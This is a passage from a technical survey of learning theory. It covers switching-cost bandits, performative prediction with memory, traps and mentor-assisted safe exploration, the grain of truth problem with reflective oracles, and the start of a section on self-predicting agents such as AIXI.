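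Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method existed. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) answered this using switching costs, where the learner loses one extra unit whenever it changes its action. This needs a memory of only one round, and a fixed alternative never incurs the extra loss. The paper constructs losses for two actions that drift up and down together, so a learner that sees only the loss of its own action can find out which is better only by switching. If one action is better by about T^(−1/3) per round, or 0.01 when T is a million, detecting the difference takes about T^(2/3) switches, or 10,000, which add about 10,000 to the learner's loss. A learner that switches far less often loses about 0.01 per round, which also adds up to about 10,000.

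That construction let the losses drift outside the usual range of 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved the bound within that range, up to logarithmic factors, and *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, November 2026) determined those factors. For K actions and T much larger than K, the best possible regret, including switching costs, is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + T/K). For two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6. Repeating one action throughout each block is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm changes action up to four times per block, at random moments, and gives more weight to losses observed just before and after a change.

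Conditions other than a short memory can also help. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows the loss to depend on the whole past but limits the total strength of the reaction to order √T. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers an opponent who responds to the learner's last m policies. The opponent's behaviour settles once the learner has used the same policy for m episodes. Policy regret evaluates each alternative policy against the way the opponent would behave if the learner kept using that policy.

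### Populations that adapt gradually

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, brought memory into performative prediction. In their model, a transition map Tr gives the next data distribution from the previous one and the deployed model: dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ). In one version, only a share δ of the population reacts in each round, so

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ).

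Suppose the theatre's public reacts this way, with δ = 0.2. The chance of a sell-out is now 0.8 times last week's chance plus 0.2 times (0.3 + 0.5p). Retraining still leads to the stable forecast of 0.6, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance instead of half. After ten rounds, 35 percent of the initial distance is left.

Slow adaptation also makes short experiments misleading. Once the public has fully adapted, a forecast of 1.0 has the lowest expected loss, 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. But if the theatre switches from 0.6 to 1.0, the chance of a sell-out rises only to 0.64 in the first week, and the expected loss jumps to 0.36. The weekly loss doesn't fall below 0.24 until the eighth week, and the theatre needs about twenty weeks to make up for the early losses. Brown and colleagues therefore judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss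 on the data that results if the model stays in place until the population settles.

Memory can also make retraining diverge. Suppose a price equals 1 + 0.6 × the forecast. Retraining, which sets the next forecast to the latest price, converges to 2.5. Now suppose the price equals 1 + 0.6 × the previous price + 0.6 × the forecast. Retraining still sets the forecast to the previous price, so each price is 1 + 1.2 × the previous one, and prices grow without limit.

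Let ε bound the effect of both the previous data and the current model on the next data. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β and γ are again the loss's smoothness and curvature. For squared loss this means ε < ½, whereas ε < 1 is enough without memory. The limit is stricter with memory because the effect of a model that stays in place can build up from ε to as much as ε/(1 − ε). Requiring this long-run effect times β/γ to be below 1 gives the same condition. The price example shows that the limit cannot be relaxed in general. Retraining still converges for the slow theatre, even though it fails the condition because 80 percent of each week's distribution carries over to the next.

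Another option is to wait for the population to adapt before retraining. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of 18,357 loan applicants that responded to a new credit model immediately, one round late or two rounds late. Waiting took more rounds overall but, except under the strongest influence, needed fewer retrainings. At a medium strength of influence, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. Waiting reduced this gap only to 2.09 percent.

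The theory requires a fixed transition map, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check that one exists. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this requirement by letting part of the data change for reasons unrelated to the model. Farina and Perdomo show that their no-regret result holds even if the data depend arbitrarily on all past models. But the result guarantees only stability. In the environment where the first action fixed all later losses, a learner can be stable and still incur a loss of 1 in every round.

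### Traps

In Brown and colleagues' setting, the effect of an old model fades. By contrast, a trap is a state or action after which lost reward can never be recovered. For example, suppose a learner faces two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the doors are reversed. The learner knows this but doesn't know which world it is in.

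Before it opens a door, the learner has the same information in both worlds, so it chooses the left door with the same probability p in each. Over T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in one world and pT in the other. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one world. The learner finds out which world it is in as soon as it opens a door, but by then it can no longer use the information.

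### The danger of trying everything

No learner can avoid every trap, so a weaker requirement, called asymptotic optimality, is only that it eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. The strong form requires that, in every computable environment, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value still available to it, with probability 1. An agent in a trap easily meets this standard because nothing it does there makes any difference. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves the strong form for bounded planning horizons by exploring more when it expects to learn more.

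Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this modest standard is dangerous. If the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either destroys itself or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.

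Their proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it jumps off a cliff only five times, although it keeps returning to the edge. Some other computable environment matches the real one until the sixth jump and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. Since the agent never makes that jump, its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep jumping. If each jump has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving a thousand jumps is less than 1 in 20,000.

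One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem sets no time limit, and an agent can also satisfy it by becoming unable to reach anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities before it could no longer harm itself. The word fits a chess program less well, because the program never had a way to destroy itself. The result also depends on the agent not ruling out any computable environment, however implausible. A Bayesian agent can give so little weight to the environment that rewards the sixth jump that it never jumps.

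### Fears that an agent never tests

Bayesian agents stop exploring when they no longer expect it to increase their reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of ½ and a second action that gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability ½ to the hypothesis that the second action always gives 0. Trying the second action in the first round is worthwhile, but after a failure in round 100 the probability that it will ever give 1 is only 1/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected benefit of another attempt is then smaller than the reward the agent would give up, so it may never learn whether the second action becomes better.

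*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the prior can keep AIXI from trying even one experiment. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π, such as always staying in one room, and define a "hell" environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Their new prior gives hell about 99 percent of the weight and the usual mixture about 1 percent. They call this a dogmatic prior.

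While the agent follows π, both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent values any deviation at less than 0.01. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from π, even if leaving the room would bring a reward of 1 in every round.

The new prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent's forecasts also become accurate for the actions it takes, but it sees only the results of those actions, so it never discovers that its fear is false. This is a major difference from pure prediction, where Solomonoff's predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecasts, and a bad prior increases its total loss by only a fixed number of bits.

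Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic priors unnatural, but they found no good rule for excluding them. Requiring a short program to translate between the prior's programming language and a standard one would still allow some dogmatic priors. In the 1 percent example, running standard programs in the dogmatic language takes only about 7 extra bits, and the translation in the other direction is also short if π is simple.

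### Ruling traps out

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, assume that every mistake is recoverable. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under a condition of this kind, even Bayes-optimal agents become asymptotically optimal if they plan far enough ahead. Other guarantees assume that the agent is reset after each episode. Limiting the environment's memory to the last m rounds has much the same effect, because older mistakes no longer matter. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent in a simulator but not for a surgical robot, which can't start again with the same patient.

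Another response is to replace worst-case regret with Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over a prior. If both worlds in the door example are equally likely, the average regret is T/2 whichever door the learner opens. If the learner is 99 percent sure that the left door is safe, opening it gives an average regret of 0.01T. This still grows linearly, but it is small because the learner already knew a lot. The dogmatic agent also has low Bayesian regret, less than 1 percent of the maximum reward under its own prior, so a low value is reassuring only to the extent that there is good reason to trust the prior.

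### Asking an advisor

An agent can also get the missing knowledge from someone else. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) introduced an approach of the same name, in which the agent can let an advisor choose the action in any round and observe the choice. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability of taking an optimal action.

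With such an advisor, the agent can delegate the first choice between the two doors. The advisor opens the safe door, and the agent has no regret. In longer problems, the agent can't delegate forever, because an advisor who is always safe may rarely act optimally. If every action is safe, for example, an advisor who chooses at random meets the requirements.

Kosoy's algorithm begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It then works as follows.

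1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and plan to follow an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
3. Update the probabilities from the results and from the advisor's choices, and discard hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

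The planning horizon H is 1/(1 − the discount factor). Kosoy proved that the average regret per round is of order H^(−1/4) and that the number of delegations is, with high probability, of order H^(1/4). When the horizon grows from 10,000 to 100 million rounds, the regret bound shrinks by a factor of ten and the number of delegations grows by a factor of about ten.

The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the numbers of states and actions are finite. The algorithm's settings depend on the horizon, so the designer must fix the horizon in advance. The regret bound contains a factor of N^(3/2) for N hypotheses. With ten hypotheses this factor is about 32, and even if all the other constants were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing until the horizon exceeded a million rounds.

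Cohen and colleagues don't require the environment to have finitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments and defers to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from doing so. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The mentor doesn't need to be nearly optimal, but Mentee explores only through the mentor's actions and may never discover what the mentor wouldn't try. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes the agent's plans, since people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger if an agent proposed them.

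Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when there is no risk of catastrophe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that must also earn rewards and may never see the same state twice. The agent asks for help when its situation differs too much from those in which it has already asked. This works only if an action that is safe in one state is usually safe in similar ones. The agent's average regret against the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks then both fall to zero. If n numbers describe a state, the number of questions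 over T rounds is at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10.

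## Predicting other learners who predict back

In the flood-warning example, the public follows a fixed rule for deciding whether to trust the office. Two rival firms that set prices every week face a harder problem. Each tries to predict the other's next price, and whatever one firm learns changes how it sets the prices that the other is trying to predict.

Game theorists study this problem in infinitely repeated games. In each round, the players choose actions at the same time, see what everyone chose and receive payoffs, with later payoffs counting for less. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to his current beliefs.

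A Bayesian player can learn to predict the other players if his prior gives some weight to the strategies they actually use. But the others are also playing best responses to their own beliefs, so his prior has to include strategies as sophisticated as his own. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class.

The smallest and largest classes of strategies don't solve this problem. A Nash equilibrium gives a class with one strategy per player, which leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior lets a player learn to predict every strategy in it. For any prior, some opponent always does the opposite of what the player forecasts, as in Putnam's diagonal argument.

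### Why a grain of truth is enough

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players learn to predict one another if each gives positive prior weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Each player needs to know their own payoffs but not anyone else's.

The first half of this result extends a theorem on merging opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let μ(h) be the true probability of a history h, and let ξ(h) be the probability that a player's beliefs assign to it. If the prior weight on the truth is w, the ratio μ(h)/ξ(h) never exceeds 1/w, as with Solomonoff's mixture. Each new action multiplies this ratio by the action's true probability divided by its forecast probability. By a standard result on martingales, the ratio converges to a positive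 number with probability 1. The factors must therefore approach 1, so the forecasts approach the true probabilities. The product of all the remaining factors also approaches 1, so the player learns to predict the whole future course of play, not only the next round.

Suppose a player gives probability 0.01 to an opponent who always shows heads and 0.99 to one who tosses a fair coin. If the opponent does always show heads, the ratio of the true probability of the observed moves to the probability the player gave them rises towards a limit of 100. After ten rounds the ratio is about 91, and the player forecasts heads on the next round with probability 0.96.

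Solomonoff's regret bound implies that, with two possible actions, the expected sum of the squared forecast errors is at most ½ ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. For w = 0.001 this is about 3.5, so the expected number of rounds in which the forecast misses the true probability by 0.1 or more is at most about 345.

The second half of the result follows because players who forecast accurately and play best responses are nearly in equilibrium. However, their forecasts become accurate only for what happens in play. Two players may cooperate forever because each wrongly fears that the other would retaliate, and neither learns otherwise. Kalai and Lehrer handle this by changing the strategies after histories that never occur, which gives an equilibrium with nearly the same course of play. *Belief Learning*, a survey article, adds that this is an equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Repeated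 games between patient players usually have a great many equilibria, so the theorem often does little to narrow down how the players will behave.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The strategy gₜ cooperates until round t, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then always defects. The strategy g_∞ never defects first. The class contains g_∞ and gₜ for every t.

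A player who expects an opponent from this class only has to decide when to defect first. After any defection, the opponent defects forever, and the best response is to do the same. Therefore, every deterministic best response is one of these strategies, whatever the prior.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the player gives weight w to g_∞, nearly all the rest to g₁₀, and a tiny share to each of the other strategies. After eight rounds of cooperation, defecting in round 9 is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, while cooperating until the opponent defects is worth 11.1 + 18.9w. If w is above about 0.15, the player therefore keeps cooperating, as g_∞ does. Otherwise it follows g₉ and defects one round before it expects the opponent to. If both players reason like this, they either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.

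Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat to the class means it no longer contains its own best responses. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best response to it is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 6.67, compared with 6 for always cooperating or always defecting. No strategy in the enlarged class alternates against tit-for-tat. If the alternating strategy were added, the class would also need to contain best responses to that strategy.

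### Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimal play

John Nachbar showed that this difficulty is widespread. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), he asked whether cautious players, who give weight to a broad class of strategies chosen without regard to equilibrium, would learn to predict one another. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), he proved that for a large class of games no beliefs satisfy all three of the following conditions.

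1. Learnability: if the players use strategies from their classes, each learns to predict the other's play.
2. Diversity: if a class contains a strategy, the classes also contain certain simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with its actions renamed.
3. Consistency: each player's class contains a best response to that player's beliefs.

Diversity holds for the usual limits on complexity if both players have the same limit. For example, both may use all strategies that remember only the last k rounds, or all strategies that a computer program can carry out.

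The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher's class contains a deterministic best response s. The other player could also run s and always show the opposite of what it picks, a strategy that Nachbar calls the evil twin of s. This strategy is a simple variation on s, so by diversity it belongs to the other player's class. By learnability, a matcher who plays s against it comes to predict it. He then foresees a loss in every round, although he could break even on average by tossing a coin, which contradicts the assumption that s is a best response.

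Randomised strategies don't avoid the problem. If a randomised strategy is optimal, so is every deterministic strategy that always picks one of the actions it might have picked. Nachbar's earlier paper assumes that the class contains at least one such deterministic strategy, on the grounds that it is simpler than the randomised one. The later paper extends the theorem to players who randomise and only approximately optimise, if the approximation is close enough.

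Nachbar also gives an example in which each player expects the other to always play heads, always play tails, or flip a fair coin every round. Each player can learn to predict all three strategies, but none of them is a best response, because a good player would adapt to the opponent's moves. One optimal plan is to play either side in round 1 and then, in every later round, play whatever beats the opponent's first move.

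Suppose both players follow such a plan and both show heads in round 1. Both then expect more heads, so the matcher keeps showing heads, while the other player switches to tails and wins every round from then on. The matcher has seen one head followed by tails, which is possible only under the coin-tossing hypothesis. Since every action is equally good against a fair coin, he sees no reason to change. He attributes his losses to bad luck and keeps showing heads forever, even though his opponent now always shows tails.

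A larger class doesn't remove the conflict, because each player still in effect assumes that he is more sophisticated than the other. If each believes that the other remembers k rounds, the best response needs a longer memory. The same conflict arises in fictitious play, an old model in which players forecast each action from its past frequency. This amounts to believing that the opponent draws every action from the same fixed distribution, but neither player acts that way.

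Nachbar claims only that caution doesn't guarantee successful prediction. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is always the better action within a single round. Norman (2022) replies that the learnability condition is too strong. For play to converge, players need to learn to predict only optimal play, not every strategy in the class, and this weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games. But the losing matcher shows that the difficulty is real in matching pennies.

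### Matching pennies with uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, placed no restriction on the players' beliefs or learning rules. Their theorem covers matching pennies and similar games under these assumptions:

- Before play begins, chance adds a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous distribution.
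- Each player knows only his own payoffs and learns about the other player only from observed actions.
- Each player always plays an exact best response and may care about the future to any degree, provided later payoffs are discounted.

If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

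In matching pennies, two good predictors who care only about the current round can't both be certain what to do. If the matcher is certain to show heads and the other player predicts this, she shows tails. If he predicts her move, he shows tails too, which makes her prediction wrong. At least one player must therefore randomise, but a rational player randomises only when two actions are exactly equally good.

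Suppose the second player gets 1.03 for winning with heads, 1 for winning with tails and nothing for losing. She is indifferent only if she expects the matcher to show heads with probability 1.03/2.03, or about 0.5074. She shows heads for certain if she forecasts 0.50 and tails for certain if she forecasts 0.51. Her forecasts depend on the history of play and not on her own payoffs, and there are only countably many finite histories, so if her payoffs are drawn randomly, the probability that she is ever exactly indifferent is zero.

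The proof is longer for patient players, because they could follow complicated but predictable patterns without randomising. Foster and Young show that if both players predict well, both must eventually randomise for many rounds in a row, since each could profit if the other were predictable. A player can be indifferent throughout a long enough stretch only if one of his payoffs has exactly the right value given the others, which again has probability zero.

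Three points make the result less damaging. A player who doesn't know her opponent's exact payoffs can still forecast as well as anyone without that knowledge. *Belief Learning* describes equilibria in which each player's private payoffs fully determine her actions, but those actions look random to the other player. Long-run frequencies of play can also match the equilibrium, as they do under fictitious play in matching pennies. Finally, the proof depends on exact optimisation. In a variant of fictitious play where players optimise only approximately, play itself converges to an approximate equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

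### Reflective oracles

A player who knows the opponent's program could try to predict the opponent by running that program. If the opponent does the same, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed avoiding this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

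A query consists of a program M, an input x and a threshold c. It asks whether M, given x and access to the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than c. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the rule is:

- if the probability is greater than c, the oracle answers yes;
- if the probability is less than c, it answers no;
- if the probability equals c, it may give either answer and may choose at random.

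Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever without any output. The oracle must then answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. In the original definition, it also has a single switching point between these values, such as 0.4. The oracle in effect divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs.

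A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is less than ½, the program outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, so the oracle should always answer yes, which contradicts r < ½. If r is greater than ½, the oracle should always answer no, which contradicts r > ½. If r is ½, the program outputs 1 with probability ½, the threshold at which the oracle may randomise, so all the conditions hold.

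A program that used a threshold of 0.7 instead would force the oracle to answer yes with probability 0.3. In both cases the diagonal argument fails because the oracle's random answer makes the program's output random. No program can use the oracle to predict its own output and then reliably do something else.

### Why such an oracle exists

One oracle has to satisfy these conditions for all programs at once. The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that permit a set of values instead of a single one. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, a candidate oracle assigns a probability of "yes" to every query and output probabilities to every program. Each candidate determines which candidates may follow it. A program's new output probabilities come from running it for one more step and looking up the old values for whatever comes next. A query's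 new probability of "yes" is 1 if the program's old probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.

Each candidate's permitted successors always form a non-empty convex set, meaning any average of two of them is also permitted. Together with a continuity condition, this guarantees that some candidate is among its own permitted successors. Such a candidate is a reflective oracle.

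The contrary program shows why it matters that the oracle can randomise at the threshold. The oracle's answer jumps from no to yes as the output probability passes ½. If the oracle could never randomise, the graph of its answers would have a gap at ½, and the line 1 − r would pass through it without meeting the graph. Allowing every mixture of yes and no at ½ fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line crosses in the middle.

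This proof doesn't construct an oracle, but Leike and colleagues found a program that approximates one. At stage k, it considers only the first k queries on a fixed list, rounds the probabilities to multiples of 2^(−k), and runs each program for at most k steps. It can then check in finite time whether a table of answers is consistent at that stage. If it is, the program tries to extend it to stage k + 1, and goes back to try another table if no extension works. Each stage has only finitely many tables, and a true reflective oracle supplies a consistent table at every stage, so each part of the answer eventually stops changing. The resulting oracle is therefore limit-computable.

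A reflective oracle can't determine whether an arbitrary program will halt. If it could, a program could use that ability to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself, without querying the oracle for that answer, and then always do the opposite.

### A class built from the oracle

A reflective oracle can be used to solve the grain of truth problem. The solution uses the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle and random bits. This class includes all computable strategies.

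This class contains a mixture of all its members, unlike the class of computable predictors. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that may never stop, so every program defines a proper strategy. A player can estimate any of these probabilities by repeatedly halving an interval, and ten queries narrow the interval to about 0.001. A player can therefore compute the mixture with the oracle, so the mixture belongs to the class.

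The class also contains best responses to the mixture. With the oracle, a player can estimate the value of each action to any precision, but it can't confirm at any finite precision that two values are exactly equal. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with one more query. Suppose the values lie between 0 and 1, with A the value of heads and B the value of tails. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + A − B) and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds ½. If heads is worth 0.62 and tails 0.58, the probability is 0.52, so the oracle answers yes and the player shows heads. If the values are equal, either answer leads to an optimal action.

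Bayesian players who use this mixture as their prior therefore give positive weight to one another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the same result for environments, namely that an agent's hypotheses can include environments that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

Suppose an opponent tries to defeat the mixture. In each round, he asks the oracle whether the mixture gives a probability above ½ that he will show heads, and then he shows the less likely side. Whenever the forecast differs from ½, he acts with certainty and the forecast is wrong by more than ½. But his program has positive weight in the mixture, so the total squared error is finite, which limits the number of such rounds. If the weight is 2^(−100), the expected number is below 140. After the last such round, the forecast is exactly ½, so the oracle answers at random and his play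 is random too.

### Convergence in known and unknown games

Leike and colleagues presented their 2016 paper as a solution to the full grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, say it didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but didn't construct the necessary class of strategies. It also incorrectly claimed that each player must know that the others are Bayesian.

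The later paper constructs the class and proves the theorem for computable repeated games with known payoff rules. If all players are Bayesian and use the mixture as their prior, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, their play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium from some time onward. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The paper also extends reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, so players can have different sets of actions.

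In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing heads and tails with almost equal probability. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but the players' randomness can come from the oracle, which may answer at random when two actions have exactly the same value.

The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, where players must also learn the rules. Bayesian players may then fail even with a grain of truth, because expecting a trap can keep them from ever trying a good action. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling. Each player draws an environment at random according to its current probability, follows an optimal policy for it until only a small share of the discounted future remains, and then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching a share of one tenth takes 22 rounds, and reaching one hundredth takes 44. The share shrinks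 over time, so the player tests each new environment for longer.

If all players do this with suitable priors over the oracle's class of environments, then for every ε the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The game can be any computable game and need not repeat. The players don't have to know at first that other players exist, because opponents are part of the environment. However, as with asymptotic optimality, a player who has fallen into a trap while exploring easily meets this standard.

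### What the solution gives up

Nachbar's theorem and this solution are compatible because the oracle's class lacks some deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues list the theorem's premises as learnability, caution and symmetry, purity, and consistency. Their class satisfies all except purity, which requires that for every randomised strategy, the class also contain a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomised strategy plays with more than some fixed minimum probability.

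Their counterexample is a strategy that uses a numbered list of all programs. In round t, it checks whether program t would output 1 with probability above ½, and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, say at number 50. In round 50, the counterexample is certain to choose a different action from that strategy. So no deterministic strategy in the class can always choose actions that the counterexample might choose.

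Nachbar considered purity natural because a player willing to toss a coin could adopt a fixed rule instead, such as always showing heads in a tie. A player with a reflective oracle can't generally follow this rule, because he can't tell an exact tie from a very small difference. The evil twin argument requires a deterministic best response within the class, and the class may not contain one.

Foster and Young's theorem assumes a continuous distribution of payoffs, which doesn't hold for the oracle's class. That class covers only countably many games, and a continuous distribution gives any countable set of payoffs probability zero. Their theorem can therefore hold for almost all real-valued payoffs without contradicting the other theorem, which is about payoffs that a program can calculate. Within the countable class, the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value because it determines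 how to complete the programs that sometimes fail to stop, and this changes the mixture's forecasts.

### One oracle for everyone

All the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. Different reflective oracles can disagree about programs that never stop and about programs that refer to one another.

Suppose two friends want to meet but can't communicate. Each uses a program to query an oracle about whether the other is more likely to go to the station or to the café, and goes there. Three sets of answers are consistent: both go to the station, both go to the café, or both choose at random with equal probability. Any particular oracle's answers are already fixed to one of these sets. If both friends use an oracle that answers "station", they meet on the first day without having learned anything. If one friend's oracle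 answers "station" and the other's answers "café", they miss each other every day.

The shared oracle therefore provides some of the coordination that Kalai and Lehrer hoped would come from learning. Nachbar concluded that players who both predict and optimise must be partly in equilibrium before the game begins. That conclusion still holds, but the prior agreement now consists of sharing an oracle rather than holding a narrow set of beliefs. Sharing an oracle is still a much weaker assumption than knowing the opponent's strategy, because the players' priors cover every computable strategy and many others.

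If the players have different oracles, the convergence theorem no longer applies. Every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so an opponent's strategy may lie outside the player's class. This problem doesn't arise with ordinary computable strategies, which belong to the class whichever oracle the player has. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a common oracle might be a reasonable model for people who share a culture or for the parts of a single mind. This is speculative, but people who share a culture often choose the same meeting place without discussing it.

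### No bound on the time

The other objection is that nobody can tell in general how long the search for a limit-computable oracle must run, because it may still have to discard a table of answers that has passed every check so far.

As with Solomonoff's predictor, a player who stops the search by a computable rule has a computable strategy, which an opponent with enough additional computing time can defeat. Two players who stop at different points also no longer share an oracle, even if they run the same search program. The theorems establish that Bayesian players can consistently predict one another, but they don't provide a way for two actual programs to do so.

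The amount of data is a smaller problem. If the opponent's program is 1,000 bits long and has weight 2^(−1000), the expected total squared error is at most about 347, so the forecasts can be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 35,000 rounds on average. This bound assumes that the player computes the mixture exactly, so it doesn't give an estimate of the total time needed. *Fixed points in mortal population games* describes the grain of truth requirement as very strict and suggests infra-Bayesianism as an alternative, in which agents need only partial models of their environment.

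## Agents that predict their own actions

Players who share a reflective oracle learn to predict one another, but none has to predict itself. Each treats its own action as a free input to a world made up of everything else. An agent that is part of the world could instead treat its action as another event to predict, like an opponent's move. It could then learn about the world from its own behaviour, and this changes which actions seem best.

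### How AIXI stays outside its model

In each round, AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and produce percepts as output. Let ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂) be the total prior weight of the programs that output e₁ and e₂ when given a₁ and a₂. If AIXI plans for only two rounds, it chooses the first action a₁ that gives the highest value of

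Σ_{e₁} max_{a₂} Σ_{e₂} (r₁ + r₂) ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂).

The sums run over everything the environment might do. The maximum reflects the assumption that the agent chooses its second action optimally after seeing e₁. Longer plans alternate more sums and maxima in the same way.

AIXI is a dualistic agent because it separates what it predicts from what it controls. The double bar marks this separation. Actions appear only to the right of the bar, so the formula contains no probability that the agent will take a given action. Taking an action also never changes the programs' weights, because only percepts count as evidence.

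AIXI couldn't add itself to its list of hypotheses. The list contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but AIXI's exact choices are not even limit-computable, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. A program's guesses can converge to choices within any fixed margin of the best, but an agent that makes those choices is still harder to compute than the environments it considers.

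### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to put the agent into its model is to remove the double bar. Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's universal mixture to predict one long sequence of alternating actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. Its forecast of the next percept is an ordinary conditional probability:

ξ(history, a, e) / ξ(history, a).

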